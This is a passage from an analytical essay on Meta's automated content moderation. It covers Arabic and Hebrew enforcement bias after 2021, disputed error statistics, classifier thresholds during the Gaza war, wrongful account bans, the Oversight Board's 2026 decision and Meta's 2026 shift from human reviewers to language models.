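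The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that the moral problem is the loss of that second chance. They say an arbitrary decision by one firm is not necessarily wrong in itself, but the same decision repeated across a whole field can shut a person out of it.

This research mostly concerns models that judge people or classify new inputs. Matching banks are an extreme case for a given image, because every platform that uses the same wrong entry makes the same mistake about an exact copy. The effect on the person posting the image is usually milder, since they can still post other things unless repeated strikes restrict their account.

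### Oversight or deployment structure

The matching software did what Meta had built it to do, so its alignment does not explain the errors. A language model that checked proposed entries against the written policy might have caught the reviewer's mistake before the cartoon entered the bank. Once the cartoon was in the bank, a stricter threshold would not have helped, nor would a better matcher, which would have found at least as many copies.

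The missing link between appeals and the bank fits both remaining explanations, since oversight includes correcting automated decisions and deployment structure includes whether those corrections are fed back into the system. The Board's findings partly support each. Leaving an alert unaddressed for a month is weak oversight. But reviewers decided 210 of 215 appeals correctly, and their decisions did not change the bank entry that kept causing the mistake, which points to deployment structure.

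If Meta had doubled the number of appeal reviewers without changing how their decisions affected the image bank, users would have recovered their posts sooner, but the software would have kept removing new copies. Letting the existing reviewers' decisions suspend the cartoon's entry in the bank would have stopped the removals. Deployment structure therefore explains the repeated removals better than oversight does. Oversight still matters because a rule that suspends entries depends on reviewers deciding correctly. If most reviewers had made the same mistake as the one who rejected this user's appeal, the rule would never have suspended the cartoon's entry.

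The two remedies differ mainly in what happens while an entry is waiting for review. The natural remedy for slow oversight is a deadline and enough staff to meet it, but the software keeps removing posts whenever staff miss the deadline. An automatic pause stops the removals even if nobody reads the alert.

Whether to pause matching while an entry is reviewed should depend on the bank. For political cartoons, a day of missed matches does little harm compared with thousands of wrongful removals. For known images of child sexual abuse, a missed match is so harmful that the software should probably keep blocking copies while someone urgently checks the entry. Meta's reply to the Board defended different standards for different banks on similar grounds, and this part of its argument is sound. But someone has to choose the default for each bank and answer for the result, which was difficult at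 Meta because no single team was in charge of the banks.

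## Arabic and Hebrew posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting or hiding their posts, and groups that track antisemitism complained that the platforms were leaving abuse up. That September, after a related case, the Oversight Board called for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, whose report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022), came out a year later.

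BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict, read individual cases, and analysed internal data on enforcement against posts from Israel and Palestine. Meta had prevalence figures for the Arabic-speaking market as a whole but not for individual countries, so BSR could not tell what share of posts in either language broke the rules. BSR also considered Meta's data too unreliable to publish in detail, and its report contains no error rates.

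Within those limits, BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. The evidence on missed violations comes mostly from interviews and internal documents, because Meta did not measure them. Meta made both kinds of error in both languages. It left up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis, and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

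### Where the errors came from

In 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. This alone could have produced much of the pattern, even if the Arabic classifier was as accurate as a human reviewer. Suppose each language has a million users, and user reports lead to 2,000 removals in each. The classifier adds 8,000 in Arabic. If nine in ten removals are correct in both languages, Meta wrongly removes 1,000 Arabic posts and 200 Hebrew ones. Arabic speakers then have five times as many posts wrongly removed per user, while Hebrew violations that nobody reports stay up. Adding a Hebrew classifier would narrow both gaps without reducing the number of Arabic posts wrongly removed.

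Dialect probably made the Arabic errors worse. BSR judged that Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic because the dialect is less common and many training labels came from reviewers who did not know it well. Crowdworkers who misjudged African American English caused a similar problem in English. The Middle East Institute adds that developers usually train language tools on Modern Standard Arabic, the written form used in news and politics, which differs considerably from spoken Arabic. Hebrew is more uniform, and most people who review it know both the language and the country.

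BSR listed as a possible cause that posts were routed to reviewers who did not speak the dialect, and internal documents from 2020 make this look likely. According to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, local staff in Casablanca did most of the Arabic review, and one document called errors on posts from outside North Africa "virtually guaranteed". Facebook blocked Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of BBC Arabic, from livestreaming because of a 2017 post in Egyptian Arabic that criticised a conservative cleric. Algorithms flagged the post as promoting terrorism, and human reviewers agreed. An internal investigation found that reviewers had wrongly acted against his posts 90% of the time in the set it examined.

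Meta also had too few reviewers. Its staff told BSR that the number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days, and the company had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

The best-known mistake of May 2021 came from a list of blocked hashtags, not a classifier. An outsourced Meta worker copying names from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, added #AlAqsa to the blocked hashtags. Searches then stopped showing posts with the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers a few days earlier. As with the Colombian cartoon, one wrong entry affected everything that matched it, but this error quickly drew public attention, and Meta explained it a day after users reported it. BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve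 new entries.

Meta's list of dangerous organisations affected Palestinians even when reviewers applied it correctly. US law forbids "material support" for foreign groups that the State Department designates as terrorist, and Meta's list reflects those designations. BSR found that governments' designations focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. According to the Brennan Center, Facebook at the time removed praise and support for terrorist groups but claimed to allow condemnation and neutral discussion. The rule had no exception for praising a listed group in its role as a government. A Gaza resident could therefore break the rule by praising Hamas for repairing a road, although an Israeli could praise the Israeli government for the same thing without breaking it.

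Violations of this policy also carry heavier penalties than hate speech or incitement. Users who did not appeal a mistaken removal kept the strike and any loss of visibility that came with it.

It is unclear how much of the policy the law requires. The US Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that the material-support law does not cover independent advocacy, so a ban on praise by ordinary users may go further than the law requires. BSR suggested that Meta fund public research into platforms' legal obligations and consider dropping the ban on praise. According to Lawfare, Meta declined to fund the research and said it would rely on its own lawyers.

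### Intentional and unintentional bias

BSR found several instances of unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no evidence of intentional bias in Meta's policies or among its staff. It calls bias intentional when a company deliberately treats some people differently, and unintentional when policies that look neutral, or that the law requires, affect some people more than others.

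A group of human-rights organisations welcomed the review but rejected this conclusion. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they described Meta's actions against Palestinian speech as "constant and deliberate".

The disagreement may be partly over what counts as deliberate. BSR looked for hostility towards a group or a wish to harm it, which interviews with a company's own employees are unlikely to reveal. The rights groups had complained about these errors for years, and the 2020 documents show that Facebook's staff knew about many of them. A company that knowingly keeps a system that burdens one group has made a choice, even if nobody there wanted the result, and BSR's two categories don't describe that situation well. But hostility to Palestinians would not explain why Meta also neglected Hebrew, which left both Jewish Israelis and Palestinians exposed to incitement.

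Meta (2025) still says that publishing its response to BSR does not mean it accepts any of the findings.

### The 77% figure

Advocates often cite the claim that Facebook's counter-terrorism software wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. WIRED traces it to a December 2020 document about moderation across the Middle East and North Africa.

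| Account | Who made the errors | What happened to the posts |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Algorithms that detect terrorist content | Wrongly flagged |
| Associated Press | Human moderators | Wrongly flagged as terrorist content |
| EFF | Algorithms that detect terrorist content | Wrongly deleted |

The Associated Press version appears in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). EFF repeats the number without mentioning that a Facebook spokesperson had told WIRED that it was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

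The wording also leaves unclear what the 77% is a share of. The plausible meaning is that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, which is a precision of 23%. Read literally, EFF's sentence means that the software deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts, which would have removed most ordinary conversation in Facebook's third most common language.

These two readings differ greatly. Suppose users write 10 million Arabic posts and the software flags 10,000 of them, 7,700 wrongly. Then 77% of its flags are wrong, but it has flagged only about 0.08% of the harmless posts. The errors are still serious for a journalist in Gaza, who mentions armed groups every day at work and is far more likely than most people to have a post wrongly flagged.

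Neither WIRED nor the Associated Press reports how many posts Facebook checked, over what period, or who decided which flags were wrong. The figure is a disputed internal estimate from 2020, probably of the share of terrorism flags that were mistaken. It does not measure the current system. It also covers only flagged posts, so it does not show how much terrorist content Facebook missed.

News outlets also differed on another figure from the same documents. The Associated Press reported that Facebook found it had wrongly removed nearly half of the Arabic posts whose takedowns users appealed. WIRED gives "nearly half" as the share of appeals in which Facebook had wrongly disabled an advertiser's account. If both describe the same finding, it covers a much narrower group than Arabic posts in general. Both versions also measure how often appealed decisions were reversed, not the error rate across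 all decisions.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article by Newley Purnell, Sam Schechner and Jeff Horwitz, reported that Meta lowered how certain its software had to be before hiding a comment. When hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered the threshold again, but only there. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* repeats the thresholds from the Journal's reporting.

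By the cost rule from the first section, each threshold implies how bad Meta considered a wrongly hidden comment compared with a missed violation.

| Threshold | Where it applied | A wrongly hidden comment is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The usual setting | 4 missed violations |
| 40% | Israel and neighbouring areas after 7 October | Two-thirds of a missed violation |
| 25% | The Palestinian territories | One-third of a missed violation |

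On this reading, Meta gave a wrongly hidden comment from the Palestinian territories half the weight of one from Israel or Lebanon. Muslim employees objected, and one wrote on an internal forum, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed."

A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so a lower threshold was needed to achieve the same result as elsewhere. If the scores were true probabilities, a higher rate of violations would not justify a different threshold, because each comment's score would already reflect that rate.

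But the scores may have been too low, because a classifier tuned in quieter times is calibrated to a lower rate of violations. A score of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. If violating comments were twice as common relative to harmless ones in the Palestinian territories as in Lebanon, and the classifier was not adjusted for this, the actual odds would be 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. Meta would then have applied the same standard in both places. By the same calculation, the first cut, from 80% to 40%, would have left the standard unchanged if the odds of a violation had risen sixfold.

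Meta's explanation is therefore coherent, but it holds only if the classifier separates hostile comments from harmless ones equally well in every dialect, which BSR had given reasons to doubt. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports that Instagram also hid comments made up only of hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and that it had no special policy for the emoji. Finding out whether the two thresholds were equally strict in practice would require speakers of each dialect to label a random sample of the hidden comments from each place.

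Lowering the threshold also had no effect on Hebrew comments that the software was not scoring. Meta had built a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier after BSR's review, but acknowledged internally in October 2023 that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew since the start of the war.

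According to an Oversight Board text reproduced in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Meta told the Board that it had also lowered the thresholds of its classifier for graphic and violent content, and that this change covered posts in all languages from both Israel and Gaza.

### Collected complaints and the word "shaheed"

That December, Human Rights Watch (2023) published the most widely cited account of how users were affected. Its researchers had publicly asked for examples of censorship of either side and reviewed 1,050 cases from October and November. They concluded that Meta had wrongly suppressed peaceful support for Palestine in 1,049 of them; the other case involved content in support of Israel. They identified six kinds of restriction, such as deleted posts and disabled accounts, and found each at least 100 times. Human Rights Watch blamed flawed policies, inconsistent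 enforcement, too much automation and undue government influence.

The cases are good evidence that these errors happened repeatedly and in many countries. The ratio of 1,049 to 1 is much weaker evidence about how unequal enforcement was, because the people who saw the request and answered it were not a random sample of users. Supporters of Palestine may have been more likely to follow the organisation, or to trust it with a complaint. The cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how many posts about the war it removed or left up. A 2026 report by 7amleh and Utrecht University covers over 3,500 cases, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, but a larger number of cases does not correct the bias of a self-selected sample.

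Some removals that users complain about follow Meta's rules. People use the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", for those who die fighting for a cause, but also for victims of violence or natural disasters, and it is a common name in some communities. Meta used to treat the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post regardless of context. ECNL, a European group that works on civil-society law, argued that such blanket removal could not be a proportionate restriction on speech.

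Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on the policy and told it that the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase. In March 2024, the Board called for an end to the blanket ban. It recommended removing a post containing the word only if the post broke another part of the policy or contained a signal of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. In July, Meta accepted this approach and said that its initial assessment showed the new rule would still catch the most harmful posts.

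A more accurate model would have made the problem worse under the old rule, because it would have recognised more references to people on the list. It could help under the new rule, which requires software to detect a weapon or a call to violence. The rule changed because an outside body had the standing to question it and the company was willing to revise it.

A later study, *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), tried to distinguish disagreement with Facebook's rules from mistakes in enforcing them. It collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had reportedly deleted. Ten Arab annotators judged each one, both by Facebook's published standards and by their own opinion. Even when they applied Facebook's standards, their judgements often differed from the company's. This suggests that users differ from Meta in how they understand the rules, and not just in how they view the conflict. The posts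 came from people who said Facebook had deleted them, so the study has the same weakness as the collected complaints. According to the paper, most of the posts expressed sympathy for the Palestinians, and many annotators presumably shared it.

### What Meta had implemented by 2026

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022, Meta promised to implement ten fully and four partly, said it would assess six more, and rejected one. In its final update, from December 2025, Meta lists 16 as "fully implemented", one as in progress and four as closed without further action.

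That total is generous because it includes four recommendations that Meta says it was already following before the review, and at least one that it had promised to implement only in part. BSR had asked Meta to add staff to the special channels through which trusted organisations and governments report urgent problems. Meta instead clarified what the channels were for and provided better reporting tools, which it says sped up its responses "in line with the spirit of the recommendation".

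In November 2024, Meta introduced the change most relevant to Arabic, a system that detects a post's dialect and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta concluded that this would make the moderation of severe violations more precise, and it expects fewer errors, but its update includes no measurements of the result. Comparing precision in each dialect before and after the launch would show how much misrouting had contributed to errors, because the system changes who reviews a post but not the rules or the list of banned organisations.

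Meta dropped two recommendations because it lacked the resources or gave other work priority. One was to tell users more specifically how a post broke the rules. The other was to track how much hate speech targets each group, so Meta still has no count to show whether antisemitic or anti-Arab abuse is rising.

Meta has also not yet published how many posts it removes after governments report them for breaking the company's own rules, although it promised to. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell how many Arabic removals began with a government report and how many with a classifier. Ashraf Zeitoon, who was Facebook's head of policy for the region until 2017, told the Associated Press that Israeli agencies flooded the company's system with requests.

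### How Meta measures Hebrew accuracy

Meta calculates a "policy precision" score for moderation decisions in many languages, including Arabic. In 2024, internal documents described calculating this score as "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions because of an "absence of translation", according to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024). A former employee said that Meta had too few reviewers who knew Hebrew and checked the accuracy of Hebrew moderation only ad hoc. Meta replied that it measured this accuracy in several ways, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

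The former employee thought the difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic. It could equally help Arabic speakers, because a company can correct errors it measures. The larger problem is that precision scores don't measure violations that stay up, which is what BSR found in Hebrew. Finding those violations requires people who read Hebrew to label a random sample of what users see, including posts the classifier scored as harmless.

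The same documents describe an image bank that Meta created after 7 October 2023. The former employee said that colleagues had noticed several images that were in the bank by mistake, but that there was no process for removing them. Meta said that removing an item was "relatively easy". The documents date from early 2024, before Meta introduced the tool that pauses faulty bank entries.

Meta's policy staffing is also uneven. According to The Intercept (2024), Meta has a policy chief for Israel, Jordana Cutler, who has described part of her job as representing Israelis' concerns inside the company. It has no counterpart who solely represents Palestinian views, and one policy director covers the rest of the Middle East and North Africa. This gives Israelis someone inside Meta whose job includes objecting on their behalf when a rule is in doubt, though it does not show that Cutler's advice changed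 any particular decision.

### Better models for Arabic, Hebrew and smaller languages

The case for better models is strongest for Hebrew. Meta left its Hebrew classifier switched off because it lacked data, and a language model that works from a written policy needs far fewer labelled examples. Running such a model on Hebrew comments would probably catch much of the incitement that Meta missed in 2021 and 2023.

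Arabic is less promising, since even the strongest moderation models performed near chance in Arabic in the test of eleven languages described earlier. The company struggles with Arabic partly because it lacks reliable labels. In 2020, according to an internal document quoted by WIRED, the hate-speech team "barely" had enough content to train and maintain its one Arabic classifier, and a lead engineer thought it impossible to build separate systems for the dialects.

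A rough calculation suggests that the cost of labeling posts was not prohibitive. A 2019 document estimated that properly training a hate-speech classifier for one market takes 4,000 human reviews a day. At that rate, thirty dialects would need 120,000 reviews a day. If each reviewer handled 400 posts a day, the work would take 300 people, or 2% of the 15,000 reviewers Facebook said it had in 2021. The calculation leaves out engineers, and some dialects might produce too few violating posts to train a classifier, whatever the budget. Still, it suggests that calling the task "impossible" at least partly reflected a decision about priorities.

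Facebook had fewer classifiers for some other languages. In 2020, it had none for misinformation in Burmese or for hate speech in Oromo and Amharic, two major Ethiopian languages, according to TechCentral. According to a 2021 internal slideshow cited in New America's *Meta's Missteps*, most of the company's safety systems were much less effective outside the US because of a lack of classifiers and human support.

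Multilingual models may narrow these gaps by applying what they learn in well-documented languages to others. The Oversight Board warns against judging them by tests dominated by English, because a good average can hide failures in smaller languages. The test labels may also be unreliable. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, that found errors and bias in labelled datasets for Kiswahili and for Maghrebi Arabic, which is spoken in North Africa. The report attributed these problems partly to changes in the languages and partly to companies hiring too few annotators who speak them.

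Better models would therefore reduce some of the errors that BSR found, but they would not change which organisations the US government designates, how cautiously Meta's lawyers read the law, or where Meta sets its thresholds in a war. Better models also depend on labels from staff who understand the posts. If Meta keeps enough of these staff, dialect routing could improve both present decisions and the labels used to train future models.

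## Account bans and the replacement of reviewers at Meta, 2025–2026

In 2026, Meta handed much of its human review to language models and laid off staff, while users complained that the company had closed their accounts by mistake. A large wave of such complaints had already come in 2025, before Meta announced that it would replace reviewers, though critics often blame the wrongful bans on the replacement.

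### Wrongful bans in 2025

In June 2025, Instagram permanently banned two British users, David from Aberdeen and Faisal from London, for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Both also lost their Facebook and Messenger accounts. They appealed but got only generic replies, according to Monitor's *Uporabniki Instagrama lažno obtoženi otroške zlorabe*, which summarises BBC reporting. After the BBC intervened, Meta quickly restored the accounts and apologised.

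Megan Conte, a history teacher in Toronto, lost 15 years of photographs, business contacts and creative work after a similar accusation. She paid to verify her mother's account, hoping to reach a person. *Meta AI Wrongly Accuses Teacher Of Child Exploitation* reports that Meta restored her account only after the Canadian broadcaster CBC contacted the company, and then wrote, "We're sorry we got this wrong".

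These apologies show that Meta banned some innocent people for one of the worst offences in its rules, and that its ordinary appeals did not correct the mistakes. They don't show how many people were affected. More than 27,000 people backed a petition about wrongful bans, but supporters didn't need to have lost an account, and people who did break the rule also have a reason to claim innocence. Experts cited by Monitor complained that Meta does not disclose how such errors arise, so it is also unproven that a classifier made each error.

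Tech Issues Today (2025) reported that the bans affected thousands of users over several months. In July, while users were complaining, Meta announced that it had removed about 10 million Facebook profiles in the first half of the year for impersonating large content producers. Even if 99.9% of those removals were correct, Meta would still have removed about 10,000 genuine profiles.

Infostart's *Bosszantó hiba* (2025) describes a different error from November 2025, in which Meta suspended the accounts of Hungarian users after they sent friends ordinary links on Messenger, such as a T-shirt in an online shop or a page about a pinball game. Meta restored some accounts within an hour of an appeal, but other users waited several hours. This looks like a fault in a link filter, and may be the unspecified bug that Meta reported for the last quarter of 2025.

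### From one post to a whole account

Meta can disable an account for too many strikes, or for a single violation if it is serious enough. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) calls the single-violation rule "one and done". The rule can apply to child sexual exploitation, credible threats of violence, human exploitation and trade in high-risk drugs.

Meta issues no strike for most violations if the post is more than 90 days old when Meta acts on it. A user can also clear a first strike for a less severe violation by completing an education programme. Meta sets separate limits for ordinary and severe strikes.

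Instagram has few penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules and only stops them from livestreaming. Users need more than 1,000 followers to livestream, so those with fewer may not notice any penalty before Meta bans them.

Requiring several strikes protects users from random errors. In the example from the first section, a user made 1,000 harmless posts and comments a year, and the false-positive rate was one in a thousand. That user had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of reaching the seven strikes that bring a posting ban. If a classifier for child exploitation wrongly flags only one harmless post or comment in a million, but a single flag closes the account, the same user has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly losing the account. This far worse penalty is twelve times as likely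 as the posting ban, even though the false-positive rate is a thousand times lower.

A more accurate model therefore helps less under the single-violation rule than under the strike system. If wrongful removals became 13% rarer and errors were independent, the chance of seven wrongful strikes would fall by 62%, but the chance of a wrongful single-violation ban would fall by only 13%. The strike system gives much less protection to someone whose dialect or subject repeatedly causes errors, because the same feature can trigger every strike.

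Meta removes or restricts so much content that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. According to The Tribune, it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026. If one in a thousand of those actions was wrong, Meta made about 33,000 mistakes in six months, and each could have led to someone losing an account.

A mistaken ban can also affect linked accounts. In the case before the Oversight Board, Meta disabled other accounts belonging to the banned user, which was reasonable because two of them had targeted the same journalist. But if the original ban is wrong, disabling linked accounts repeats the mistake, as happened to David and Faisal. Infostart reports that people who manage social media for clients lost access to the clients' pages and advertising accounts when Meta blocked the managers' private profiles.

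Some users told the Board that strangers had broken into their accounts and used them before the ban. In such cases, the classifier may have judged the post correctly, but the penalty still falls on the wrong person. A more accurate classifier would not help unless the system also checked who controlled the account.

Under the cost rule, a score can be high enough to justify removing a post but too low to justify a ban. Suppose that leaving up a post of child exploitation is 100 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one. Removal is then justified when the probability of a violation is about 1% or more. Suppose also that leaving an offender's account open is 100 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and a wrongful permanent ban is 1,000 times as bad. A permanent ban is then justified only when the probability is about 91% or more. For scores between 1% and 91%, the platform could remove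 the post and freeze the account until a person reviews the case.

In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, similarly propose requiring human review before the permanent ban of an established account run by a person. They would consider temporary restrictions during the review. They exclude new and automated accounts because human review is expensive and one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second.

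### The Oversight Board's decision of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta had referred the case, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and five of its posts. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third directed a sexual insult at her. The others contained an anti-gay slur against politicians and a picture of an apparent sex act with a call to deport the couple.

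The Board upheld the ban because of the two threats and agreed that Meta was right to remove all five posts. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. SMEX (2026), a Lebanese digital-rights group, wrongly describes the principles as recommendations to Meta.

The principles ask platforms to:

- explain which violations bring strikes and which bring an immediate ban;
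- give banned users detailed reasons, including the role of automation and of any government request;
- let users argue their appeals in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases;
- share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence;
- publish the number of disabled accounts by rule, region and language.

The Board had found Meta's existing explanations hard to follow and in places contradictory. On one page, Meta says it may stop a user from posting for 30 days after five strikes, and on another, after ten.

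More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's terms for submission. Many commenters said that Meta had permanently banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. Many also thought that software alone had decided both the ban and their appeal. The Board reported this claim without confirming it. It called the reported experiences "anecdotal", and its rules did not allow it to hear these users' cases. It did state that an appeal is not effective if it only puts the decision through the same automated process again.

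The case it decided differed greatly from those the commenters described. Internal experts at Meta had chosen the ban. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the account was close to the limit at which the strike system would have disabled it. Meta's error was to leave two death threats up until the journalist complained to employees she knew. David, Faisal and Conte also got the right result only after someone with better access to Meta intervened. These are selected cases, but they are consistent with the explanation that weak oversight leads to missed violations as well as wrongful bans.

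In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell writes that he constantly hears from users desperate to find a human being to consider their case. He says Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most of these must be fake, given how many fake accounts Meta reports. Guaranteeing human review for all of them would be impossible, so any guarantee depends on first distinguishing established accounts from disposable ones.

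### The replacement of reviewers in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would enforce its rules with more advanced AI and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supplied reviewers. Meta expected the change to take a few years and promised to deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Meta said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier systems had covered about 80 languages.

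Meta also promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that, according to Meta's Transparency Center, human experts make the final decision on these appeals. This conflicts with the commenters' belief that no person had considered their appeals, although many commenters were probably describing bans from before March.

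In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. These percentages are shares of the requests for human review, not of all moderation decisions, since older classifiers had always handled most posts without a reviewer.

Summaries of the article differ on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta* (2026) describe it as the situation in June 2026. The later date fits Meta's own account much better. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said it was still testing the advanced systems,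 and in its report for the first half of 2026 it said it was beginning to deploy them. Some of the replacement may have happened earlier, since language models were already removing harmless posts from review queues in early 2025. The safest conclusion is that Meta had reached half by June 2026 and that the 2025 date is probably a mistake.

The newspaper's sources said Meta was mainly trying to help pay for its large investments in AI, and that the change would save it billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the purpose was to improve quality. Some insiders thought the rollout was too fast and that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta also disputed.

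At the same time, in late May, Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 to AI work, Báo Hà Tĩnh reports. These totals cover the whole company, so they don't show how many moderators left. Contractors instead lose their work when Meta does not renew their employers' contracts.

On 25 November, The Guardian published anonymous interviews with several Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or even two-thirds of their members. This employee had tried several times to consult a moderation team and found that Meta had disbanded it. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, Meta was letting go of low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled the more complex cases. The employees said that the software often removed harmless content, especially in languages other than English, and that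 appealing had become much harder, even for users who knew someone at the company.

The employees are well placed to know which teams still exist and whether anyone answers an appeal, but they are less reliable on what causes the errors. Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that language models work alongside older classifiers, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems classify and rank posts. The employees said the reasons for some decisions were very hard to identify. Some did not rule out political influence on the algorithms, but said it was difficult to verify. Meta called claims of political enforcement unfounded.

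The March rollout and the May layoffs can't have caused the bans of 2025. Appeals were already failing then, and a single accusation could lead Meta to close several accounts. Replacing reviewers could still have made these problems worse, particularly if it removed people who would have corrected a wrongful ban.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta mainly justifies the change with tests in which language models made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and caught 10% more actual violations. According to The Decoder, these tests were done since March 2026. Published accounts omit what counted as a mistake, which languages the tests covered and who decided the right answers, and nobody has independently verified the results. The improvement is much smaller than the 60% reduction in mistakes that Meta announced in March, but that figure covered only adult sexual solicitation.

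Whether fewer "mistakes" would mean fewer harmless posts removed depends on whether the word covers wrongful removals or only missed violations. Suppose a test contains 1,000 violations, and human reviewers catch 800, miss 200 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that catches 10% more violations finds 880 and misses 120, but it could still wrongly remove 100 or more harmless posts.

| What counts as a mistake | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes, 13% fewer | Harmless posts the model removes |
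|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals only | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations | 300 | 261 | 141 |

If Meta counted only wrongful removals as mistakes, the model is better in both respects. If it also counted missed violations, the same two percentages are compatible with a 41% rise in wrongful removals. The first reading is more likely because Meta normally uses "mistakes" to mean wrongful enforcement, but Meta hasn't published the counts needed to confirm it.

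An average error rate can also fall while the rate rises for some users. Suppose reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language, while a model makes mistakes in 8% of cases in the languages that account for nine-tenths of the work and in 15% of cases in the rest. The model's average is 8.7%, 13% lower than the reviewers', even though the error rate in the remaining languages has risen by half. The employees' complaint about languages other than English and Meta's figure could therefore both be correct. Independent tests of moderation models have also found large differences between languages.

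A lower error rate could still mean more errors in total because, as employees pointed out, software works much faster than people. If a model makes 13% fewer errors per decision but acts on 50% more posts, the total number of errors rises by about 30%.

The result also depends on who judged the models' decisions. According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If reviewers with the same training also supplied the answers counted as correct in the test, a model could score well by repeating their errors. A panel that included speakers of each dialect and did not know which decisions came from a model would be a better judge.

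It is also unclear which reviewers and which model Meta compared. A model can more easily outperform a contractor who has seconds for each post than a specialist who has time to examine an account. Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one model is weak evidence of another's error rate, so Meta would have to repeat the comparison after the switch.

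In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the March plan's potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers from harmful material. They also asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, which the 13% figure does not show.

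Meta's published precision figures did not fall between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which somewhat supports its position. But these averages could hide many more wrongful bans for a rarer offence.

### Counting takedowns

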